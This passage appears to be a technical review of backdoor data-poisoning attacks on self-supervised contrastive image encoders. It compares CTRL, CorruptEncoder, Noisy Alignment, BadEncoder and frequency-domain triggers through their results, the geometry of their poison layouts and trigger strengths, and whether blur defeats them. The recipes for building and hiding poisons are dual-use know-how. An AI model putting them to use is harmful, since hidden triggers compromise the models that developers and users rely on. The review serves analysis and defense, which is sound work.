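Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), much the same team, returned to the question in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They varied the size of a patch trigger and found the same rise and fall in attack success. The images are 32 pixels wide, and chance is about 10%.

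| Side of patch | Share of image | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.1% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 2.4% | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 9.8% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 22% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 39% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The numbers are noisy. The same paper also reports a rate of 33.2%, rather than 57.0%, for SimCLR with a 5-pixel patch. But the near-zero rates for large patches are informative because they are far below chance. The classifier almost never put images with these patches in the target category, even when they belonged there. The encoder clearly responded to the patch, but it placed the images away from the target category. The MSF encoder poisoned with Rottweilers failed in a similar way.

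To measure how much of the original picture's content remains after the trigger is added, Li and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the features of a clean image and those of its triggered copy. The mutual information fell gradually as CTRL's trigger grew stronger, and the attack worked best while some of it remained. They conclude that a poisoned image needs both the trigger, which links it to the other poisoned images, and the picture's content, which links it to the target category.

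Li and colleagues found that in contrastive attacks, the losses on poisoned and clean images fall at similar rates, which complicates the idea that the trigger is simply an easy feature. In supervised attacks, the loss on poisoned images often falls much faster, sometimes to zero within a few epochs.

This is surprising if the encoder learns the trigger first. In a SimCLR batch of 512 images with 1% poisons, the trigger alone would narrow the search for a poisoned view's partner from 1,023 candidates to about 11. An encoder that relied on the trigger from the start should do better on poisoned images early in training.

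Li and colleagues also built classifiers on intermediate layers of a poisoned ResNet-18, which has four main stages. The attack success rate was 15.2% with features from the second stage, 54.2% from the third and 86.4% from the end of the fourth. Clean accuracy rose over the same stages, from 64.5% to 83.1%. Early layers may well detect the trigger, but its link to the category gets stronger as the encoder's representation of categories improves.

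### The push between poisoned images

Contrastive training also pushes different images apart, including the poisoned truck images. In the linear model, a shared trigger adds $\alpha^2$ to the similarity of two such images. The loss penalizes this similarity because each image is a negative for the other, and the encoder can reduce the penalty by responding less to the trigger.

The temperature $\tau$ determines the strength of this pressure. At $\alpha = 0.78$, the trigger adds about 0.61 to the similarity. Counting only that contribution, another poisoned image weighs about 440 times as much as an unrelated image at $\tau = 0.1$, 21 times as much at $\tau = 0.2$ and twice as much at $\tau = 0.8$.

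Sun and colleagues tracked alignment and uniformity losses on the poisoned images while SimCLR trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They compared SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and their own BLTO, which optimizes its trigger against a simulated learner. BLTO had a lower alignment loss than the other two, so the embeddings of two augmented views of the same poisoned image were more similar. Its uniformity loss was much higher, so its poisoned images stayed closer together in the embedding space. BYOL and SimSiam showed a similar pattern.

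BLTO also had by far the highest success rate against SimCLR, at 91% compared with 32% for CTRL and 21% for SSL-Backdoor. Sun and colleagues argue from this that a good trigger must keep poisoned images together despite the push toward uniformity.

The losses don't establish cause and effect. A working backdoor gathers triggered images near one category, so the uniformity loss would be high whenever the attack succeeded, whatever the cause. A better test would vary how strongly training pushes images apart while keeping the trigger fixed.

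Changing SimCLR's temperature comes close to such a test. BLTO's success rate rose from 90.9% at $\tau = 0.1$ to 91.3% at 0.2, 95.5% at 0.5 and 96.8% at 0.8. (The paper appears to have swapped these figures with those of another experiment, since the figure at $\tau = 0.2$ matches BLTO's main SimCLR result.) The increase fits the argument but is small. SSL-Backdoor would be a better attack for this test, because BLTO's trigger is optimized to survive contrastive training.

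Other results give the uniformity argument less support. BYOL and SimSiam have no term that pushes images apart, yet Sun and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 SSL-Backdoor was less effective against them than against SimCLR. Saha and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet-100, where BYOL was more vulnerable than MoCo v2. The CTRL paper reports that larger batches generally helped the attack, even though they also give SimCLR more negatives. Pushing images apart may weaken some backdoors, but it probably isn't the main reason patch attacks fail.

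### Symmetric and asymmetric alignment

Li and colleagues divide attacks into two classes by how they are supposed to work. In the first, which includes SSL-Backdoor, the encoder learns a rigid trigger as a key feature of the target category. They call the second symmetric alignment, and CTRL is an example. Its trigger survives augmentation, so both views of an image contain it, and aligning those views makes the trigger look like part of the category.

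These classes overlap more than the division suggests. The one-view experiment indicates that SSL-Backdoor also needs the trigger in both views, and the cross terms in the CTRL derivation apply equally to a patch that appears in both crops. The practical difference is that CTRL's pattern covers the whole image, so cropping can't remove it.

In asymmetric alignment, only one of the two views contains the trigger. Some attacks create such pairs deliberately. CorruptEncoder combines a reference object, a background and the trigger in one picture to exploit random cropping, and Noisy Alignment joins a triggered image to a reference image. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), who describe Noisy Alignment in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, criticize earlier attacks for depending on a fragile, implicit co-occurrence of the trigger and the target object.

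One crop of a composite picture may show the trigger on a street scene while the other shows only a truck. Ignoring the trigger doesn't make these crops match, because the street still differs from the truck. If the backgrounds vary from poison to poison, the trigger is the one thing the first crops have in common, so moving its features toward the truck's reduces the loss on all of these pairs. In the one-view experiment, by contrast, the encoder could match the crops by ignoring the trigger, because both came from the same Rottweiler picture.

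The rigid-feature explanation therefore fits SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, while the explanation based on different views fits attacks that use composite pictures. In SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, the cross terms are a plausible but unproven reason that the trigger joins the category. The low count of 52 false positives is weak evidence about whether composite attacks work, since the experiment didn't include the kind of pair they rely on.

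### Does invariance cause the weakness?

Earlier studies found that self-supervised training can make models more robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a trained model. The CTRL paper speculates that invariance causes both this robustness and the vulnerability to backdoors. An encoder that gives altered copies of an image similar features should be harder to fool with small changes. But the same training gives triggered images features similar to those of the target category.

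The one-view experiment and the measured entanglement reasonably support the second half of this claim, and Jigsaw and RotNet support it more weakly. However, the effect depends on what the encoder becomes invariant to. Invariance to cropping can help the attacker if the trigger survives cropping, but the one-view experiment suggests that invariance to the trigger itself protects the encoder.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) gives another example of invariance working against the attacker. It found that invisible triggers designed for supervised classifiers performed poorly against self-supervised encoders, and attributes this to the triggers' resemblance to ordinary augmentations such as random grayscale and color changes. An encoder trained to ignore those changes has trouble telling a triggered image from an augmented one.

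The link to adversarial robustness is less certain. Cropping and recoloring don't directly train an encoder to ignore adversarial changes. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* explains how adversarial contrastive learning adds this training, by generating adversarial versions of an image and treating them as extra positive views. A direct test of a trade-off would vary the amount of invariance and measure both kinds of robustness, which the CTRL paper doesn't do.

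A model can also be vulnerable without invariance training. Supervised classifiers don't need a loss that compares views, yet the supervised version of the attack in the CTRL paper succeeded almost every time once the trigger was strong enough. In that model, the triggered images and the clean images of the target category formed separate clusters in feature space and had only their label in common.

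## Composite images that exploit random cropping

Composite poisons place two unrelated pieces of content in one image, so two random crops may each capture a different one. Because the attacker chooses both, a few images of the target category can be enough for the attack.

### PoisonedEncoder

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) used composites to get one chosen photograph misclassified without a trigger. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a certain photograph of a stop sign "speed limit". They join that photograph to a reference image, in this case a picture of a speed limit sign. The attack uses four arrangements, with the photograph on the left, right, top or bottom.

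Finding the best possible poisons is a two-level optimization problem. The attacker wants the photograph and the reference images to have similar features, but those features come from an encoder trained on the poisons. Solving the problem directly would require the developer's dataset and loss function, which the attacker doesn't have. Composites avoid this difficulty because when one crop lands on the stop sign and the other on the speed limit sign, the developer's own training makes the features of the two signs more similar.

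Liu and colleagues tested the attack on SimCLR with 50 reference images and a poison rate of 1%. They ran ten trials per setting, each targeting one photograph. After pretraining on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in eight trials when the final task was STL10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles), nine when it was detecting face masks and five when it was classifying satellite images. After pretraining on the full ImageNet, it succeeded in seven of ten trials on face masks. Ten trials are too few for small differences to mean much. The poisoning also moved the features as intended, raising the average cosine similarity between the photograph and the reference images from 0.18 with a clean encoder to 0.69 with a poisoned one.

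Success depended heavily on the target category. For most STL10 categories, all nine trials succeeded, but for dogs only one did. The classifier was 49.5% accurate on dogs, compared with 71.5% overall. If it misclassifies the reference images of dogs, giving another photograph similar features won't get that photograph classified as a dog. Later composite attacks have the same weakness.

Liu and colleagues also used the method to plant a backdoor. They pasted a 10-by-10-pixel patch on pictures from other categories and joined each to one of 50 airplane pictures. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, an STL10 classifier built on the poisoned encoder labeled 96.5% of triggered test images "airplane". The patch is large, covering about a tenth of a 32-by-32-pixel image.

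### CorruptEncoder

*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced CorruptEncoder, a backdoor attack that needs only three reference images. Joining whole pictures would repeat the same three backgrounds throughout the poisoned images, so the encoder might link the trigger to a background, such as a lawn, instead of the dog standing on it. CorruptEncoder therefore cuts out the object and pastes it on an unrelated background, with the trigger elsewhere in the picture.

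The attack places the dog and the trigger so that two crops are likely to separate them. For square crops of side $s$, let $p_1(s)$ be the probability that a crop falls entirely inside the reference object, and $p_2(s)$ the probability that a crop contains the whole trigger without touching the object. Zhang and colleagues maximize

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where $S$ is the shorter side of the canvas. When the object and the trigger sit side by side, the best position for the object is in a corner, which leaves the largest free area. The best position for the trigger is the center of that area, where the most crops can contain it and still miss the object. The canvas should be exactly as tall as the object, because extra height only adds crop positions that don't help.

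A wider canvas leaves more room for crops around the trigger but makes a crop less likely to land inside the object. Zhang and colleagues found numerically that the best canvas width is about twice the object's, and the measured attack success rate (ASR) also peaked at that width.

In CorruptEncoder's main experiments, 650 poisoned images (0.5%) were added to a 100-category subset of ImageNet, which was used to pretrain an encoder with MoCo v2. The trigger was a 40-by-40-pixel square. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for one target category in each of four downstream tasks. The first task uses the same 100 categories as pretraining, and the second uses 100 others. The table also includes SSL-Backdoor, which used 650 reference images, and a backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder, which used the same three reference images as CorruptEncoder.

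| Final task | SSL-Backdoor | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 ImageNet categories | 5.5% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet categories | 14.3% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 4.6% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1.0% | 44.4% | 89.0% |

CorruptEncoder's advantage over PoisonedEncoder was largest for Rottweilers, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.6% compared with 7.3%. Repeated backgrounds could explain this, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, although they don't isolate that cause. CorruptEncoder also reached 93.4% after pretraining on COCO, whose photographs don't center on single objects. There is good evidence that the attack works through separated crops, since forcing the two crops to lie close together cut its ASR from 89.9% to 0.9%.

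CorruptEncoder+, an improved version of CorruptEncoder, addresses the weakness that PoisonedEncoder had with dogs. Training that moves the trigger's features toward those of the reference object also moves the object's features toward the trigger's, possibly away from those of its own category. The attacker therefore uses some of the poisoned images to join reference images to additional pictures of the target category, which helps keep the object's features close to that category's.

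Adding five pictures and using 130 of the 650 poisoned images this way raised the attack success rate from 72.1% to 93.6% for cat and dog breeds, and from 89.9% to 97.8% for the 100 other ImageNet categories. When 390 of the poisoned images were used this way, the rate for the breeds was only 88.4%, presumably because too few were left to carry the trigger.

CorruptEncoder+ performed less well in later tests. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, who designed Noisy Alignment, tested it on ImageNet-100 with the original reference images. They measured an ASR of 55.1% for MoCo v2, 20.4% for BYOL, 26.1% for SimSiam and 42.1% for SimCLR. They trained for 300 epochs, rather than the 200 used in the original MoCo v2 experiments. In separate CorruptEncoder runs, ASR reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often fell.

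Chen and colleagues suspect that uniformity, the loss's tendency to push images apart, gradually weakens the association between the trigger and the reference object. But the attack success rate (ASR) also fell with BYOL, whose loss doesn't push images apart, so uniformity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dai and colleagues found that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder both performed at chance level when the target category was already in the pretraining data, although CorruptEncoder had originally reached 96.2% under that condition.

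### What an attacker with control of training can do

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) studied a much stronger attacker, who fine-tunes an already trained clean encoder and then distributes it. The attack minimizes a weighted sum of three losses. The first makes the features of images with the trigger similar to those of a reference image. The second keeps the reference image's features close to those the clean encoder produces, and the third does the same for ordinary images.

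BadEncoder succeeded on 95.0% to 99.7% of test images in the main experiments, with a single reference image per target category. In one test, removing the loss that keeps the reference image's features close to their original values reduced the success rate from 99.7% to 59.2%. Success also depended on the reference image. One truck picture gave 99.7%, while two others gave 11.6% and 0.2%. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker needs only one that the final classifier recognizes.

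BadEncoder adds losses to training. An attacker who can only insert images can't do this, though CorruptEncoder+ partly imitates the loss that protects the reference image. Chen and colleagues use BadEncoder as an approximate upper limit on what poisoning could achieve. Its attack success rate on ImageNet-100 was between 94.2% and 98.4%, far above what they measured for CorruptEncoder+. They designed Noisy Alignment to close this gap.

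### Suppressing what the original image shows

Let $u$ be the feature vector of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the feature vector of some other image with the trigger. Noisy Alignment starts from the split

$$v = (v^\top u)\,u + v_\perp$$

The first part points along the reference direction. The second, $v_\perp$, is at right angles to it and contains everything else that the encoder detected. With $a = v^\top u$, the cosine similarity between the two images is

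$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a panda among trees. The trigger might contribute $a = 0.5$ while the panda and trees give $v_\perp$ a length of 0.87, so the cosine similarity is 0.5. A classifier may still label the picture "panda" because the evidence for that label is strong. If training shrinks the length of $v_\perp$ to 0.3 and leaves $a$ unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.86. Chen and colleagues call this noise compression, where the noise is the content of the original picture.

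At test time, an image's content and the trigger indicate different categories. This never happens in SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images, so they do little to train the encoder to ignore the panda.

If features have length 1, then $a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2 = 1$, so increasing one part necessarily shrinks the other. Compression is therefore not a separate goal that an attacker can add to alignment with the reference direction, although Chen and colleagues argue that earlier poisoning attacks pursued only alignment and lacked compression. In practice, the attacks differ in which images the poisons pair, but CorruptEncoder had already put the trigger on unrelated scenery, and the backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder had already joined triggered pictures from other categories to reference images.

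Chen and colleagues fed triggered images and reference images directly into training as pairs of views, using the ordinary contrastive loss. This "oracle poisoning" reached an ASR of 96.1% to 98.5% on ImageNet-100, about the same as BadEncoder, so the attack doesn't need a specially designed loss if these pairs occur in training. An attacker who can only add images to the training data can't create the pairs directly, but random cropping can produce them from a composite image.

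### The layout of a Noisy Alignment poison

To make a poison, the attacker pastes the trigger on a picture from any category and puts this picture next to a reference image of the same size. The attacker aims to maximize the probability that one crop lies within the triggered picture and contains the whole trigger while the other lies within the reference image.

Two theorems give the best layout for two square images placed side by side on a canvas. The first places the reference image against one end of the canvas and the triggered image in the other half, with the trigger at that image's center. The second sets the canvas to exactly the height of the images and twice their width, with no gap between them. The poisoned images also use mirrored and vertical versions of this layout.

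Suppose a canvas has height 1 and width 2, with the reference image in the left half. The crops are squares of side 0.5, and the trigger is a square of side 0.22. A crop's left edge can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5, and its top edge anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The crop lies within the reference image if its left edge is between 0 and 0.5, which has probability $0.5/1.5$, or about 33%.

The trigger runs from 1.39 to 1.61 horizontally, so a crop includes its full width if the crop's left edge is between 1.11 and 1.39, a range of 0.28. The vertical range is also 0.28. The probability of capturing the whole trigger is therefore

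$$\frac{0.28 \times 0.28}{1.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.105$$

The chance that the first crop shows the triggered half and the second shows the reference half is $0.105 \times 0.333$, or 3.5%. Since the crops can also come in the opposite order, about 7% of pairs of views are useful to the attacker. A gap of 0.5 between the pictures would reduce this to about 4%, because more of the possible crop positions would be useless.

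Crops this small cover only 12.5% of the canvas, whereas Chen and colleagues set the minimum at 20% in pretraining. If crops are square and their areas are spread evenly between 20% and 50% of the canvas (the largest square that fits), the chance of a useful pair averages about 4%. With 650 poisoned images and 300 epochs, that still gives roughly 7,500 useful pairs.

When the reference object is square, CorruptEncoder uses this same layout. The canvas is twice as wide as it is high, the object fills one half, and the trigger is at the center of the other half. The layout theory therefore can't explain why the two attacks perform differently.

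### Noisy Alignment's results

Chen and colleagues used about 650 poisons on ImageNet-100, a poison rate of 0.5%, with a 50-pixel trigger. On CIFAR-10 the trigger was 8 pixels wide. The paper gives the CIFAR-10 poison rate as 0.5% too, but its stated count of about 2,500 poisons is 5% of that dataset. The table shows ASR for encoders that they trained or, for BadEncoder, modified.

| Dataset and attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
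|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-100** | | | | |
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| Oracle poisoning | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| BadEncoder | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| SSL-Backdoor | 67.6% | 40.1% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Noisy Alignment | 75.9% | 72.6% | 79.9% | 85.6% |
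| BadEncoder | 72.2% | 81.8% | 65.1% | 77.9% |

Noisy Alignment clearly beats the other two poisoning attacks in the table, except with BYOL on ImageNet-100, where it barely beats SSL-Backdoor. On the same dataset, it matches oracle poisoning with SimSiam but falls about 27 points short with BYOL and 33 with SimCLR. One likely reason is that a composite produces the right pair only occasionally, while oracle poisoning does so every time.

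The comparison with CorruptEncoder+ doesn't isolate the effect of noise compression, because Noisy Alignment also uses many more reference images, which could account for much of its advantage. By default, it uses as many reference images as poisons, or about 650 on ImageNet-100, while CorruptEncoder+ was designed to work with fewer than ten. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's ASR kept improving up to about 1,000 reference images. It needs fewer different pictures to carry the trigger, since its ASR leveled off at about 200 of those.

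On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment beat BadEncoder with three of the four training methods, even though BadEncoder was supposed to be the upper limit. This probably reflects a weak run of BadEncoder, since Jia and colleagues had reported an ASR of 98.5% or more for it in all four of their main experiments with CIFAR-10, though each of those pretrained the encoder on one dataset and tested it on another. Dai and colleagues later ran Noisy Alignment on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of only 1% and found an ASR above 88% for all four training methods, so the attack's success doesn't depend on one team's setup.

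On ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues' attack kept an ASR above 50% when they lowered the poison rate to 0.2%, or about 260 images, and when they shrank the trigger to 30 pixels wide, less than 2% of the area of a 224-pixel-wide image. Using one layout for all the poisons gave a higher ASR than mixing the four layouts, though they kept the mixture because they hoped it would generalize better. Liu and colleagues had found that mixing arrangements helped PoisonedEncoder, but they ran only ten trials per setting.

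An attacker can also target several categories at once, each with its own trigger. With SimSiam, ASR was 97.4% and 98.3% in two tests with two targets, about 96.6% with three, and 92.7% and 94.3% in two tests with four. Each target had its own set of 650 poisons, so four targets required about 2,600 images, or 2% of the dataset. These tests don't show how well several backdoors would work if they had to share 650 poisons.

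The attack was weaker when the pretraining data and the final task came from different sources. After pretraining on ImageNet-100, the attack success rate for MoCo v2 was 59.0% on STL10 and 42.9% on CIFAR-10, and for SimSiam it was 52.1% on STL10 and 49.8% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who posts images on the web is likely to face this mismatch, since they can't know what data the final classifier will use.

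### Anyone who looks can see the composite

These poisons are easy to notice. A Noisy Alignment poison is plainly two photographs stuck together, one with a colored square in the middle, and a CorruptEncoder poison has an animal pasted into the corner of an unrelated scene. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* similarly criticizes colored patches because a human inspector can notice them.

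Blending the trigger into the picture makes it fainter, but the join between the composite's two contents remains visible. Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 88.2% with a blended trigger, compared with 82.3% with a patch in the same test. Zhang and colleagues reached 71.7% with a blended trigger and 89.9% with their patch.

A join between two pictures doesn't prove that an image is poisoned. Liu and colleagues use examples from an image search to show that side-by-side pictures also occur naturally online. A reviewer would have more reason to be suspicious of several composites with the same colored square, but Chen and colleagues note that scraped collections often go into training without manual review.

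## Faint triggers in the frequency domain

Composite poisons and colored squares are easy to spot. Frequency-domain triggers avoid this by changing nearly every pixel very slightly.

### What changing one coefficient does

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For a color channel of $M \times N$ pixels, it computes one coefficient for each pair of frequencies $(u,v)$:

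$$F_{uv}=\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,w_{uv}(i,j)$$

$$w_{uv}(i,j)=a_u b_v\,\cos\frac{(2i+1)\,u\pi}{2M}\,\cos\frac{(2j+1)\,v\pi}{2N}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the value of the pixel at position $(i,j)$, counted from zero, $w_{uv}$ is the wave, and $a_u$ and $b_v$ are scaling constants. The indices $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of half-cycles that fit across the image in each direction. Low frequencies represent smooth regions, and high ones represent edges and fine texture. The inverse transform adds the waves back together, each weighted by its coefficient.

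Adding $\delta$ to a single coefficient therefore adds $\delta\,w_{uv}(i,j)$ to every pixel, creating a faint wave across the whole image. On a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, $w_{uv}$ never exceeds 1/16, so adding 50 to one coefficient changes each pixel by at most about 3 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Every crop still contains part of the wave.

*An Invisible Black-Box Backdoor Attack Through Frequency Domain* (2022) had already used such waves as backdoor triggers. CTRL applies the idea to self-supervised encoders.

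### How CTRL makes a poison

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li and colleagues convert a picture of the target category from red, green and blue to a format with one channel for brightness (luminance) and two for color (chrominance). They apply the DCT to the two color channels, add 50 to the coefficients at frequencies 15 and 31, reverse the transform and convert the picture back. At test time, the attacker makes the same change to any image, but adds 100 instead of 50.

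Li and colleagues change only the color channels because people are less sensitive to small changes in color than in brightness. They use high frequencies because fine patterns are harder to see, although they expect lower frequencies and larger changes to make the attack more effective. As in SSL-Backdoor, only pictures of the target category carry the trigger, so when the encoder learns to align two views of a poisoned truck picture, it can entangle the trigger with trucks.

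The trigger strengths used in training and at test time reflect different risks of detection. Poisoned images have to pass any inspection of the training set, but the attacker prepares the test image and may accept a more visible trigger there. The test-time strength also has no effect on clean accuracy.

If frequencies 15 and 31 mean the coefficients (15, 15) and (31, 31), a poisoned image differs from the original by about 3 levels per color value (root mean square).

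### What ordinary augmentation leaves of the wave

Li and colleagues describe the trigger as resistant to augmentation, but it resists some augmentations better than others. Flipping an image left to right leaves the trigger almost unchanged, because a DCT wave is its own mirror image, except that the sign reverses when the horizontal frequency is odd.

Every crop contains the wave, but resizing the crop stretches the wave. The smallest crops in these experiments cover 20% of the image, and enlarging one to full size makes the wavelength about 2.2 times as long. Two views of a poisoned image therefore usually show the pattern at different scales.

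Random grayscale is a bigger problem for the attacker. The trigger changes only the color channels, so converting a view to gray removes almost all of it. Li and colleagues turned 20% of views gray, so both views keep their color in 64% of pairs and exactly one does in 32%. In SSL-Backdoor, pairs with the trigger in only one view seemed to teach the encoder to ignore it. Hiding the trigger in the color channels may therefore weaken the attack, though Li and colleagues didn't test a version that also changes brightness.

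### Results at a 1% poison rate

The table gives ASR in the original CTRL experiments and in a later repetition by Sun and colleagues. Both poisoned 1% of the training images, and neither used Gaussian blur as an augmentation.

| Dataset | Experiment | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sun and colleagues | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
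| CIFAR-100 | Original | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sun and colleagues | 53.5% | 85.7% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | Original | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Sun and colleagues | 46.6% | 43.2% | 35.6% |

In the original experiments, CTRL clearly beat a randomly placed patch on all three datasets. On ImageNet-100, the patch reached only 5.5% to 10.2%. The ImageNet-100 experiments used images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and encoders with 40% to 46% clean accuracy, so their results are weak evidence about the full-size images that developers normally use.

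### Poison rate and trigger strength

With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CTRL's attack success rate rose by 61.2 points when the poison rate increased from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a success rate of about 24% at 0.1% poisoning. At 0.5% poisoning, the success rate was close to 50%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning 0.1% of the images gave a success rate of 12%, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

Trigger strength at test time matters just as much. Li and colleagues kept the strength at 50 in the poisoned images and varied it in the test images. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 36% at a test strength of 50 to 99% at 250. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of at least 99%, but the main CIFAR-10 result for SimCLR is 85.3%, at a test strength of 100.

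A strength of 250 is no longer especially faint. By the same calculation as before, it changes color values by about 16 levels (root mean square). That may not matter to an attacker who submits images to an automated system, but it would matter to one who needs the test image to look normal.

### Different encoders and classifiers

In Li and colleagues' experiments with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CTRL worked on all four encoder architectures, but its attack success rate was 85.3% for ResNet-18, 79.8% for MobileNet-V2, 54.8% for SqueezeNet and 38.3% for ShuffleNet-V2. These results don't support their conclusion that CTRL is insensitive to the encoder's architecture.

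Full fine-tuning weakens the backdoor without removing it. At a trigger strength of 100, ASR was 86.3% when only the classifier was trained and 71.7% when the encoder's weights were updated too. At a strength of 50, the two methods differed by about two points (67.3% and 65.1%). The 67.3% is much higher than the 36% measured at the same nominal strength in the test-strength experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why.

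Training the classifier on more labeled data made the attack stronger, as it did for patch triggers, and also more consistent.

The backdoor also affected classifiers for other datasets. After SimCLR pretraining on CIFAR-100, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 55.7% accurate on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones. When the new task lacked the target category, classifiers tended to assign triggered images to similar categories. With "truck" as the target, for example, they labeled triggered images "bus", "pickup truck" and "train".

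### How much the results vary

Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice of images to poison matters. They compared random selection with choosing images near the center of the target category in feature space and with choosing images spread across different clusters. Random selection worked best on CIFAR-10, but no method was consistently best on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100, a 1% poison rate means 500 images, which is exactly the number of training images in each category. If all three methods used that rate, they must have selected the same images, yet their ASRs for SimSiam were 83.9%, 78.6% and 53.9%. Differences of up to 30 points would then come from chance variation between training runs, and small differences between CTRL experiments would mean little.

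Sun and colleagues attribute their different results to better training, since their CIFAR-10 encoders reached about 90% clean accuracy, compared with about 80% in the original experiments. That could explain why CTRL's ASR fell on CIFAR-10. But their encoders were also much more accurate on ImageNet-100, where CTRL's ASR for SimCLR more than doubled, so accuracy alone can't explain both changes.

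Dai and colleagues tested CTRL and rated it highly sensitive to the dataset and the training method. Later researchers have also used stronger poisons. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, which uses CTRL to test a defense, sets the trigger strength to 100 on CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 0.5%.

### Gaussian blur can defeat CTRL

Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbors, which removes mostly fine detail. CTRL's trigger is fine detail, so blurring should weaken it.

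Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam. Adding blur to the augmentations cut CTRL's attack success rate from 35.6% to 1.0%, the level they measured for a clean encoder. The encoder's clean accuracy fell from 73.7% to 71.0%.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness on CIFAR-10 with four training methods.

| Training method | ASR with blur | ASR without blur | Clean accuracy with blur | Clean accuracy without blur |
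|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 11.2% | 40.1% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| BYOL | 13.4% | 67.9% | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| SimSiam | 13.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| SimCLR | 22.0% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 69.1% |

Blur slightly increased clean accuracy here. Chen and colleagues used about 2,500 poisons, five times as many as the original experiments used, but three of the four results were still barely above chance when training included blur.

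The trigger still had some effect on these encoders. With blur, MoCo v2 was 82.3% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 63.7% accurate on triggered ones, though it assigned few of the misclassified images to the target category. But on ImageNet-100, where CTRL's ASR was between 0.1% and 4.7%, the trigger changed accuracy by less than half a point for every method, so it seems to have had almost no effect on those encoders.

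### Why the blur is so effective

An ideal Gaussian blur shrinks each wave by a factor that depends on its frequency. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, the share of the wave that remains is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\pi^2(u^2+v^2)}{2\cdot 32^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. At $\sigma=1$, the wave at (15, 15) keeps about 11% of its strength, and the wave at (31, 31) keeps practically none. Enlarging a crop before blurring it offers some protection, since a longer wave survives better. If the crop is half as wide as the image, the wave at (15, 15) keeps about 58%.

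The usual recipe for SimCLR and MoCo v2 on ImageNet blurs only half of the views, with $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 2, so the trigger still appears at full strength in many views. However, alignment works on pairs of views. With 20% of views gray and half of them blurred, both views are in color and unblurred in only about 16% of pairs, compared with 64% without blurring. In most of the remaining pairs, at least one view has a weakened trigger, so the encoder can match the views better by relying on the truck. This probably explains how blurring only half the views can defeat the attack.

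Leaving out blur was normal for CIFAR-10, as the original SimCLR experiments on that dataset also did so. It is less common with larger images, which are closer to those in a web-scale collection. CTRL's CIFAR-10 results are therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on such a collection.

### A frequency trigger chosen to survive filtering

An attacker can choose frequencies that blur affects less. Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, around the same time as CTRL. They passed pictures of the target category through filters such as a Gaussian blur, listed the 50 coefficients that changed least, and selected the few whose values varied most from picture to picture.

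The attack then sets each selected coefficient to a fixed value slightly above its average. The size of the change therefore depends on the coefficient's original value, whereas CTRL adds the same wave to every image. As a result, the visible pattern differs between images, which is meant to make the trigger harder for a defender to reconstruct.

For automobiles in CIFAR-10, the method chose the coefficients (1, 10), (1, 9) and (0, 10). An ideal blur with $\sigma=1$ leaves about 61% of the wave at (1, 10), compared with 11% of CTRL's wave at (15, 15). The attack changes brightness as well as color, so converting a view to grayscale doesn't remove the trigger.

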